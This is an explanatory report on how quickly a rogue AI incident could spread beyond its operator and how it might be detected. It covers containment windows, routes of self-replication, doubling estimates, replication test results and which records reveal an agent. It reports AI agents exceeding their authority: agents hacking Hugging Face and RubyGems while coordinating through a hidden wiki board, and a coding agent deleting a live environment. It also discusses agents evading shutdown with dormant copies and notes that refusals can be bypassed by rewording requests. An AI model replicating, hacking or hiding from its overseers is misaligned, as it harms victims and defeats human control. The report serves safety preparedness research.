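# Warning time and detection of a dangerous AI incident

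## What warning time is, and when an AI incident has spread

Warning time is the time left to stop an AI incident once people able to act have recognised it. Similarly, a tsunami warning gives people only the time left before the wave reaches the coast. The feared AI incident is one in which a system acts without authorisation and keeps running after its operator tries to stop it. How long authorities would have depends on how quickly somebody notices and where the system is running by then, because a company can switch off its own servers but not computers it doesn't know about.

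### Agents, weights and hardware

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which software gives the model a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The model can then plan a step, carry it out and use the result to plan the next one. Users often set the goal in ordinary language. An agent can run commands itself, whereas a chatbot suggests them for the user to run.

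A model is a file of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of a connection in a large network, and training adjusts the weights until the network performs well. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Copying the file leaves the original in place, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model released this way. Others keep the file on servers they control and sell access over the internet.

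Hardware limits who can use the file. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, though the most capable models may still need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware than small ones, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study of whether agents can copy themselves from computer to computer. However, an agent does not have to copy its weights to every machine it uses. The software around the model can run on one machine and send each request to a model in someone else's data centre. The owner of that data centre can then cut the agent off if they know which customer to look for.

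### Loss of control, and incidents short of it

Bengio and colleagues define "loss of control" as cases where at least one general-purpose AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They focus on active loss of control, in which the system itself undermines human control. They set aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, and which has no first unauthorised action from which to count warning time.

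Other definitions are wider. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as any situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) say control is lost when the operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. A US Senate bill is wider still and includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares many definitions, including RAND's and the Senate bill's, and proposes a scale instead. The scale runs from "deviation", which causes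 some harm and is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at possibly great cost, to a "strict" form that is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

The choice of definition affects when an alarm should sound. Stix and colleagues reasonably worry that loose usage will lead people to raise needless alarms over minor events. But an incident meets the narrow definition only when control is already extremely hard to regain, so an alarm that waited for that point would always come late. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the narrow definition because he is planning for catastrophes, and it serves that purpose well, but a warning has to concern something earlier.

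An AI incident can be contained or spread. In a contained incident, an AI system acts without authorisation, but its operator knows everything it runs on and can switch all of it off. In a spread incident, the system, or agents acting for it, runs on machines or accounts that no single operator knows of or can switch off. A spread incident is not necessarily a loss of control. For example, a phone call to the hosting company may be enough to remove a single copy of the system from a rented server.

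A contained incident can still do harm. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, was given a routine bug to fix and instead deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent reached a machine outside the company's control. Most harmful incidents seem to be accidents like this. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 attempts. It found that most incidents with real-world harm had involved no attacker, and that the agent had missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task.

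### Forewarning and warning

"Warning" can mean two kinds of evidence, which call for different responses. Long-range forewarning is evidence, gathered over months or years, that AI systems in general are becoming dangerous. Warning of an incident under way is evidence that a particular system has already done something dangerous.

Capability tests give forewarning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a test called RepliBench to measure autonomous replication, which is a system's ability to set up working copies of itself. The test measures the parts of that ability separately, including obtaining the model's weights, deploying the model on new machines and acquiring money or computing power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites the institute's results, in which measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw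 no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations. An official could have learnt from these figures that an escape was becoming more feasible, but not whether one had begun.

Counts of odd behaviour in ordinary use can show a trend, but they don't identify which machine to disconnect. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number grew 4.9-fold over the period, though some of that growth may reflect more people using AI tools and posting what they saw.

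*AI Loss of Control Risk*, an Institute for Security and Technology report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, uses such evidence to assign graded warning levels. Level 0 means normal operation, with no indicators in research, testing or production. Because laboratory findings count, the level can rise when no incident is in progress. The institute's *Q&A* (2026) about the report describes the framework as a way to track "warning shots" and tell policymakers about them before a point of no return.

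Forewarning gives people time to prepare, which can shorten every later step. It also leaves policymakers with what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Judgements about the evidence can also become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues concluded from work published before December 2025 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and the agent incidents of 2026 came afterwards.

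A company can have plenty of forewarning and still get no incident warning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's safety staff fear that a new model may soon copy itself to a remote data centre. Their tests have already shown that it can find weaknesses in the software that confines it. But the evaluators do not believe they could tell if the model were planning to deceive them, so nobody would know when the incident began.

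### The timeline and the test

An incident passes through five points. Onset is the first unauthorised action. Detection comes when somebody notices any trace of the incident, such as unusual network traffic or an unexplained bill. Recognition is the judgement that the trace belongs to an AI system acting outside control. Then somebody with authority decides what to do, and somebody carries it out. Gruetzemacher gives a similar sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery, taken from standard practice in computer security.

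Detection and recognition are separate steps, though easy to confuse, and different people may do them days apart. For example, an accounts clerk who queries a cloud bill has detected the incident, but if the clerk's manager attributes the bill to a forgotten project, nobody has recognised it.

Against these steps runs the containment window, the time from onset until switching off the known machines would no longer end the incident. Warning suffices only if

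**detection delay + recognition time + response time < containment window**

where the detection delay runs from onset to detection and the response time covers both decision and action. Warning time is the containment window minus the detection delay and the recognition time. It can be negative. It can also be positive and still too short, if the response takes longer than the time left.

Two cases with invented numbers show how the sum works. In both, an agent in a company's cloud account starts using machines that nobody assigned to it, and an engineer notices the extra load after 30 hours. Colleagues take 6 hours to establish that the agent is responsible and 2 more to get approval and shut everything down, for a total of 38 hours. The incident is contained if the agent would have needed 100 hours to get a working copy onto a server outside the company, but it has spread if the agent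 needed only 20.

| Invented case | Detection delay | Recognition time | Response time | Containment window | Warning time | Shutdown at hour 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 30 h | 6 h | 2 h | 100 h | 64 h | ends the incident |
| Spread | 30 h | 6 h | 2 h | 20 h | −16 h | leaves a copy running |

The staff did the same work at the same speed in both cases. In the case where the incident spread, the window had closed ten hours before anyone noticed anything, so instant recognition and shutdown would have made no difference. Only earlier detection or a slower escape could have helped. With a 37-hour window, the staff would have had one hour of warning but needed two.

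Passing the test means only that people can still end the incident. Harm can accumulate before they do, as it did during the 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services. The test is also far easier to apply after an incident than during it, because nobody can yet be sure when it began or whether a copy has already left. In both invented cases, the engineers see the same screens at hour 38 and have the same reason to think they have finished.

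### What changes at the boundary

Inside the operator's systems, logs record what each machine does, and investigators can in principle list every machine the agent accessed. The logs may show a file leaving, but not what happens to it on the computer that receives it. Evidence of that is held by an internet provider, a cloud company or a private owner who has no reason to look. Bollinger and colleagues find that outsiders can observe less of an agent the more it runs on local machines rather than in the cloud.

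When an AI incident spreads, the authority to stop it is divided among several owners, as is the evidence. The operator of a contained system can decide alone to shut it down. After spread, several owners have to act, possibly in different countries, and each must first accept that the problem is real. If they act one after another, any copy still running may be able to replace those already shut down.

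Finding a copy proves that the system has spread but doesn't show how far, because copies need not keep a list of one another or stay in contact. Gruetzemacher raises the possibility that a hostile system would leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start again once emergency measures relax. He therefore treats stopping the system and eliminating it as separate tasks. Nobody has seen a system do this outside a scenario, but it wouldn't require great cunning, because an idle copy does little that anyone would notice.

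A real incident may be contained in one respect and partly spread in another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded, according to the summary in its *Progress Report* (2026), that these agents were plausibly able to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents working on its own without any human knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so. Every machine involved might belong to the company, which could switch it off if it knew what was running there. Such an incident is contained in that the company has the power to stop it, but it has already partly spread because nobody at the company knows about it.

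An incident can also be easy to stop when nobody can locate all of it. If an agent's software runs on a dozen unknown computers but its model stays in one data centre, one provider can stop them all by closing an account. Whether an incident has spread therefore depends on how much of the system somebody can locate and how many parties have to act together to stop it. Both can change by the hour, and they can improve if investigators trace copies faster than new ones appear.

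### The claim that warning may come too late

Somani and colleagues caution that containment may be ineffective if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A stronger claim is that warning may not be available after an incident has spread. This is partly true by definition, because no warning time is left once switching off the known machines no longer ends the incident. Whether spread would usually come before recognition, and whether anybody would then notice soon enough for slower and costlier measures to work, are empirical questions. Gruetzemacher thinks some incidents could move faster than human decision-making and be very hard to detect in time for certain kinds of containment.

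An AI system that needs large amounts of specialised hardware cannot run on an ordinary household computer, which limits where it can spread. It must also take its weights along, recreate them or keep calling a model hosted elsewhere. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the most advanced reasoning runs through a small number of cloud providers, so traffic to those providers is the most reliable place to look. They base this on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and acknowledge that there has been no confirmed loss-of-control incident to test it on. The argument is also weaker for models with published weights running on private machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* adds that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to cheap hardware, where containment is much harder. Bollinger and colleagues also say that the opportunity for detection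 is open but may be closing.

A spreading system may also become easier to detect as it makes more copies. Each copy uses electricity and computing time that somebody pays for, and gives one more person a chance to notice. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may, in a significant number of cases, be substantially easier to detect than milder ones. But the traces multiply only as the copies do, so a spreading system may not become easy to notice until well after the containment window has closed. How long after depends on how fast it grows and who is in a position to see it.

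## How an AI system could spread, and how quickly

An AI system could spread beyond its operator's control in three ways. It could copy its weights to other machines, run through accounts at a company that hosts models, or be installed by institutions until a great many depend on it. How quickly it spreads depends on what has to move, since a copy of the weights needs a powerful computer to run on, while an agent that calls a hosted model needs only an account.

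### Copying the weights

To spread by copying its weights, an agent has to put the weights file and the software that runs it on a new machine, then start the model there. The machine needs enough memory of the right kind, and the agent might rent it or break into it. Published weights are easy to get. In the tests for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, without anyone suggesting it, even though they could have copied them from the machine they were working on.

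A commercial model's weights stay on the company's servers and are much harder to get. When the same researchers tested Claude and GPT models, the agents couldn't copy themselves, so they installed Qwen, a model with published weights. A commercial model that spread this way would be installing a different and probably weaker model, which might not be able to make the next copy.

Hardware is the other limit. The largest Qwen model in those tests has about 119 gigabytes of weights and runs on two high-end chips, which rent for $5–8 an hour. Two smaller versions each run on a single older chip, which rents for $1–2 an hour. Running a thousand copies of either smaller version would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, so an agent that rents its chips needs a substantial income. An agent that breaks into servers instead has to find reachable, poorly defended ones with suitable chips. Few servers on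 the open internet have such chips, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* identifies this search as the likely main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

The containment window closes when the first working copy starts on a machine that the operator doesn't know about. It may close sooner if the agent leaves behind a small program that can fetch published weights later. Michael Bailey, who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, expects something closer to the second case. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he suggests that an AI botnet (a network of hijacked devices) would put a small coordination tool on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. Such a botnet would have far less data to move than one that copies the weights to every device, but its tools would be useless if defenders found and cut off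 whatever sends the instructions.

### Running through a provider's accounts

An agent can multiply by opening more sessions with a model that a provider already runs. It only has to copy its instructions, its memory files and the software around the model, which are tiny compared with the model's weights. It needs an account and a way to pay, or a stolen access key. The provider supplies the chips, so the agent doesn't have to find hardware. New copies could start about as fast as the provider accepts requests.

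The provider can also limit customers by checking their identities, capping their spending and closing their accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of some of the skills an agent would need to get past such limits, including passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. Bollinger and colleagues expect this route, where the concern is what an agent does with its access, to become more important and the theft of weights less so, because models increasingly gain ability from the computing they use while answering and not only from training.

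As long as all of the agent's sessions run under one known account, closing that account ends the incident. The containment window ends once the agent has access that its operator doesn't know about, such as a stolen key or an account at a second provider. The agent would still be easier to stop than if it had copies on strangers' computers, because only a handful of companies would have to act.

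Agents can also extend an incident without starting new copies, by drawing in agents that are already running. The incident can then grow as fast as agents can message each other. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes OpenAI's cyberattack on Hugging Face in 2026 as the work of many agents in separate training and evaluation settings. The agents had coordinated for several weeks through improvised channels.

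### Adoption by institutions

In the third route, institutions buy the system, connect it to their records and pay for the hardware, so no break-in or theft is needed. Bollinger and colleagues model two threats, one of which is an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed but that pursues its task beyond the limits its operators intended. They rank this threat as the nearer-term priority for detection because current systems already have the abilities it requires. An agent that escapes and gathers its own resources would need abilities that systems had not fully demonstrated as of June 2026.

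*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a broader danger in which dependence on AI gradually weakens human agency, even though no single system behaves badly. Warning time cannot be measured for this danger because it has no starting point. Adoption can also put a system in thousands of places before an incident starts. If a software update contains a fault, every institution that installs the update may have the fault on the same day, without the system copying itself.

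Budgets, purchasing rules and staff caution limit the speed of adoption. The containment window is harder to define for this route than for the others, because somebody knows about every machine and could in principle switch it off. In practice the window closes when institutions can no longer do their work without the system, which may happen before the first unauthorised action. Bollinger and colleagues found a mechanism for this dependence in several strands of their research. As agents prove useful, operators check their output less critically, lose track of what they have done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

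### Doubling

Copies of an AI system can make further copies, so their number can grow by doubling. If N0 copies exist at the start and the number doubles every d days, then after t days there are

**N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)**

copies. Starting from a single copy, the time to reach N copies is

**t = d × log2 N**

where log2 N is the number of doublings needed. A thousand copies take about ten doublings, because 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. The doubling times in this table are illustrative.

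| Copies, starting from one | Doubling time of 7 days | Doubling time of 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 70 days | 10 days |
| 1,000,000 | 140 days | 20 days |

Until available machines run out, a thousandfold increase in the number of copies takes the same time, however many copies there are at the start.

In the invented company's case, the agent got a working copy onto an outside server at hour 20, and staff shut everything down at hour 38. If the number of outside copies doubled every week, there would probably still be only one at hour 38. If it doubled every day, there would be one or two, and if it doubled every hour, there would be about 260,000, provided that many suitable machines existed. The staff have missed the containment window in all three cases, but in the first two a few phone calls might still be enough to get the outside copies shut down.

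The formula describes an average and is least reliable at the start. If there is only one copy and somebody happens to reinstall the server it runs on, the spread ends.

### The hardware ceiling

Doubling cannot continue once most of the suitable machines are taken. If K is the number of machines that the system could use, a standard correction gives

**N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/d))**

This curve is S-shaped. At first nearly every suitable machine is free, so the number of copies roughly doubles at regular intervals. Later, more and more attempts hit machines that already run a copy, and the number of copies levels off at K.

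Suppose that 10,000 machines are suitable and the doubling time is 7 days. The system reaches 1,000 copies on day 71, compared with day 70 if the number of machines were unlimited. It reaches 9,000 on day 115, compared with day 92. The limit on machines caps the final size but barely slows growth in the first weeks, when stopping the system would be easiest.

Scarce hardware also slows spread in the early weeks by lengthening the doubling time. If one machine in a thousand is suitable, rather than one in a hundred, an agent that searches at random has to check ten times as many, on average, to find one. The ceiling, K, rises when somebody publishes a smaller model that works as well as a large one, and falls when owners secure their machines.

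### Computer worms

Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help, are the best-measured case of this kind of growth. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red* (2002). Slammer, which infected at least 75,000 computers, spread far faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Its growth slowed after a few minutes because the copies sent so much traffic that parts of the network ran out of capacity.

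An AI system that carries its weights to each new machine will not double in number within seconds. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet. The large Qwen model is 119 gigabytes, about 300 million times as large, and takes at least 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, which is fast for an office connection. At 100 megabits per second, it takes more than two and a half hours. Slammer could also run on any computer that had the flaw it used, whereas a model needs a machine with enough memory and has to work through each step of the next intrusion.

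Computer worms are a better guide to the shape of an AI system's growth curve than to its speed. Both spread through a limited pool of poorly protected machines, and both can keep spreading after their author has lost interest or been arrested. But Code Red and Slammer could each infect only computers with one particular flaw, so fixing that flaw left them no machines to infect. An AI agent could try a different weakness on each machine, so no single fix would protect them all.

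The Mirai botnet, which knocked Amazon, PayPal and Twitter offline for many users in 2016, is a closer comparison in one respect, because it ran on everyday devices such as routers and internet-connected cameras. Bailey, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget that it already worked on many kinds of device, but that supporting each new kind of chip took human work. An AI model doing that work would be new. He expects this to change the economics between attackers and defenders, but doubts that it will produce new kinds of attack.

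### What replication tests have found

In 2024, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* gave the concern its usual name and treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. AI companies had already included replication in their safety policies, but have since given it less weight, while models' measured ability to replicate has risen. As *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* recounts, Anthropic's policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

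The rise from 5% to 60% on RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's test of the separate skills, comes from 11 of the 20 evaluations. The institute reports that by the third quarter of 2025 the best models did well on simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to get themselves running on new machines and to keep their access. It adds that a model would also have to use the skills in sequence without anybody noticing, which is much harder than passing a separate test of each. The institute judged real-world success unlikely at the time.

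Other researchers tested whole sequences but made the start easy. In 2025, Xudong Pan's group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters replicated in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target machine. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports a study from the same group in which 11 of 32 models replicated after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Because of this prompting, the result is weak evidence that a model would start by itself, but it suggests that little encouragement is needed.

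*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested hacking and model copying together in May 2026. In more than 1,000 runs, an agent had to break into a practice server, copy a set of weights onto it and start a model that answered requests. The table shows the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the agent refused the task. The Claude models installed Qwen's weights, not their own.

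| Model | Controlled the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

Breaking in was not the main difficulty for any of the Claude models. The oldest usually failed to move the weights, and its successor moved them but rarely got the copy to run. Opus 4.6, which came nine months after Opus 4, did both. The UK institute had seen models struggle at these later stages in 2025, so its reassurance from that year is outdated, at least for easy targets.

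The targets were also easy, since each had no defences and one simple weakness that the agent knew where to find. The large Qwen model refused 62% of the time, and counting those runs as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. However, rewording the request could often get round a refusal, and anyone with a model's published weights can train it not to refuse.

The researchers then tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave one instruction to an agent on a server in Canada, and with no other help it produced a chain of working copies in the United States, Finland and India. This shows that a copy can also copy itself. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. Each copy had only one target to attack, so the chain grew by one copy at a time. In a separate series with the large Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to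 9% for the second and 6% for the third, although the targets also differed.

These rates give a rough doubling time. If every copy keeps trying and a share p of attempts succeed, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + p in each round, and doubling takes ln 2 / ln(1 + p) rounds. At 6%, that is about 12 rounds, or half a day if a round lasts an hour. At 81%, it is little more than one round. To stop the growth, defenders would have to remove about 6% of the copies in each round at the lower rate and almost half at the higher rate. These estimates assume that a new, poorly defended server with the right chips is always available. Outside a laboratory, the copies would spend most of their time looking for one.

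### Smaller models on cheaper devices

If smaller models could do the same work, the search would be shorter. In an Anthropic report dated 12 October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They believe small models may be months away from replicating on such devices, with a doubling time of days and no central point from which to shut them off.

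The experiments tested parts of this prospect separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers spread a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 43 minutes to write. Each additional copy of such a system would need 15 more boxes.

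In another experiment, an agent had to spread across eight simulated devices that the researchers had left open. GLM-5.2, a model with published weights and 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on each device. No other model with published weights completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The models small enough to fit on the cheap devices therefore cannot yet replicate reliably.

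If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026. That would mean passing a simplified test, and the two expect working replicators some time later. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry about the summer of 2027. Bailey was less impressed, because the simulated devices were trivially easy to enter and splitting a model across several machines is not full replication. Neither Canal nor Bailey doubted that self-replicating models would come.

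Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions have built a prototype virus that combines some of these parts. It uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on the victims' graphics chips. The infected machines supply the computing power for the next infection, so the virus needs no account that a provider could close.

### Whether it has happened outside a test

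By the end of October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case of an AI system spreading and sustaining itself outside a test. Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed loss of control in June, and the specialists who spoke to Engadget in late October still described self-replicating models as a future development.

Anthropic made the largest published search of the logs. After one of its models reached real systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of, all from evaluations built by one partner, and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence about Anthropic's own testing and training, but the search could not detect a copy of a published model running on a stranger's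 server, because no AI company would have the transcripts.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario posted on the AI Alignment Forum, had the first rogue systems appearing in mid-2026 and growing to about 100,000 copies by November. Growth from one copy at the beginning of July would require a doubling time of just over seven days. Nothing in the public record resembles this scenario. A population of that size would be hard to overlook, though one that had stopped growing at a few dozen copies might well go unnoticed.

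### How much protection scarce hardware gives

For now, scarce hardware is the best reason to expect an AI system to spread slowly. The models most able to replicate need expensive chips that few exposed servers have, and the owners of those chips have reason to monitor their use. An agent that could run only on such machines would have to search for a long time between copies.

This protection is already weakening as smaller models become more capable. Qwen3.6-27B needs one chip and succeeded more often than the Qwen model that needs two. Another Qwen model's success rate rose from 0% to 13% between two versions, both with 35 billion parameters. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that models of this size are close to running on the best consumer graphics cards. If they reach that point, possible hosts would include gaming computers as well as data centres. Falling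 prices also help an agent that rents its machines, since the same income pays for more copies.

An AI agent that runs through a stolen account does not need to find its own hardware. It can use the provider's best chips, and the account's owner may not notice until the bill arrives. The argument that scarce hardware would limit an AI's spread therefore applies to copied weights but hardly at all to stolen accounts, where protection has to come from the provider's own checks.

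Slow spread can also go unnoticed. A replicator on television boxes might take days to double in number, but the boxes' owners have no security staff and would probably blame a sluggish picture on their internet connection. An agent could spread faster in a data centre, but owners there measure the use of their machines by the hour, so they might notice it sooner.

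## What traces a spreading system leaves, and who can see them

A running AI system leaves evidence with everyone whose machines, networks or services it uses. Most of this evidence exists within seconds, but it is scattered among people who collect it for other reasons, such as billing customers or fixing faults. As the system spreads, new evidence appears further from the developer, who knows the most about the system.

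| Evidence | Who holds it | How soon it exists | Who looks at it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model and its replies | The company that hosts the model | Seconds | The host's safety staff and automated checks |
| Chip use | The owner of the machine | Seconds | Operations staff, for faults and capacity |
| Bills | The cloud provider, then its customer | Hours for usage, up to a month for an invoice | Accounts staff |
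| Network traffic | Network operators and the machines at each end | Seconds | Security staff in larger organisations, rarely anyone at home |
| Log-ins and access keys | The service that issued them | Seconds | Fraud and security teams |
| Payments | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency ledgers | Seconds to days | Fraud and money-laundering checks |
| Code and posts on public sites | The site, and often anyone who visits | Seconds | Site administrators and volunteers |
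| Damage or strange messages | The victim | When the victim notices | The victim |

### The developer's records

The company that hosts a model has the fullest view of it. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), the record of a single request can include the model used, the agent that sent the request, the response time and the cost. Some companies also store the text of the request and the reply.

Even so, such records can miss much of what an agent does. If an agent runs a program, its log will contain the command and whatever the program printed, but perhaps not the files the program opened or the computers it contacted. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes this problem on users' own machines, where the user sees only the result and the agent's own log. Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning steps, so the user sees the actions but not the reasons for them. Software that monitors the operating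 system can supply the missing actions. However, according to *AgentSight* (2025), such software cannot distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one, because it has no record of what the agent was trying to do. An investigator therefore needs both kinds of record and a way to match them.

Somebody also has to read the records in time. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) notes that the usual logging tools collect evidence for people to inspect afterwards but do not act on it during the run. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that built and published an iPhone app almost unaided. It made up a phone number instead of asking for the real one, and the researchers learnt of this only when they went through the logs. On some platforms, the logs may be gone by then. Agentverse, a service that hosts agents, keeps only recent log entries and sends no alert when an agent behaves unexpectedly,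 according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026).

A developer may also monitor its public products more closely than its own experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test environment in which OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Outsiders can seldom check such claims. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited validation by independent evaluators.

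### Evidence held by other companies and victims

A cloud provider measures the use of its chips for billing, so it has a record of every copy that runs on its machines. But the cost of one agent is unlikely to attract attention in a large company's cloud bill. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might produce 5 million tokens a day, for which a model provider would charge about $75.

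The customer's bank can see a payment to a cloud company but not what ran there. Bollinger and colleagues found little research on the financial traces of agents and warn against assuming that an agent would pay for computing power at all. Internet providers can see which addresses a machine contacts and how much data it sends, though encryption usually hides the content. UK law requires them to keep records for a year. Those records could help investigators reconstruct how a system spread, but nobody routinely searches them for AI systems.

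Victims hold evidence of log-ins and intrusions, and many have staff who look for it. Those staff are trying to stop the intruder, whether it is a human or an AI. One cybersecurity specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this wouldn't help them stop it. The evidence can then go unexamined for months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports an account by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, of activity going back to 13 May, when the agents used two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to probe the site. OpenAI disclosed part of this activity in August, and Wiedermann-Moeller found the rest in September.

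Victims and developers often hold different parts of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that an authority watching an agent misbehave, such as the police or a website's abuse team, cannot see which account the agent uses to reach its model. The company that supplies the model can see the account and the requests, but not what the agent does elsewhere. In July, Hugging Face detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent, but learnt only the following week that the agent was OpenAI's, according to KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. OpenAI did not connect the agents it had been running with the attack until Hugging Face wrote about it publicly on 16 July, according to people quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*.

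*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to link an agent to an account in a model company's records. An authority puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, the agent passes the text to its model, and the company searches its records for that text. This could identify the account quickly, but only if the agent uses a company's model and the company cooperates.

### What the public can see

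Some of the evidence from 2026 was public from the start. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by researchers including members of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Almost all the posts survive in public logs. About 98.5% of the edits came from IP addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nhóm tác nhân AI có liên hệ với OpenAI sử dụng wiki*. Those addresses don't reveal which customer was using the service. The researchers could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

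Public evidence on one site can lead to other sites. Inc. Russia reports that an independent researcher, Kenneth Russell DeGraff, matched codes and document numbers from the wiki with material on at least six other public sites. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) bases its analysis on the packages that agents had uploaded to RubyGems, a public software library. Hundreds of these packages had "oai" in their name or as their author. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that OpenAI later confirmed its agents had used the site.

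RubyGems noticed the flood of packages at the time and suspended new sign-ups for several days. But the wiki researchers who connected the activity with OpenAI began their search after the company had acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, and they used a language model to predict where its agents might have gone, according to Inc. Russia. So far, public evidence has been more useful for tracing the extent of a known incident than for discovering a new one.

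### Twelve traces and two threats

Bollinger and colleagues wanted to know how much outsiders could detect using open-source intelligence, the systematic analysis of publicly available information. They interviewed 14 specialists from fields including AI security, cyber operations, nuclear non-proliferation and human-rights investigations, and withheld the specialists' names so that they could speak freely.

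The first of the study's two threats is a "power-seeking agent" that escapes and gathers its own resources. In the study's hypothetical case, an agent inside an AI company obtains extra computing power over several weeks and copies itself to outside machines. Several copies are already running when researchers notice the unusual consumption and try to isolate the agent.

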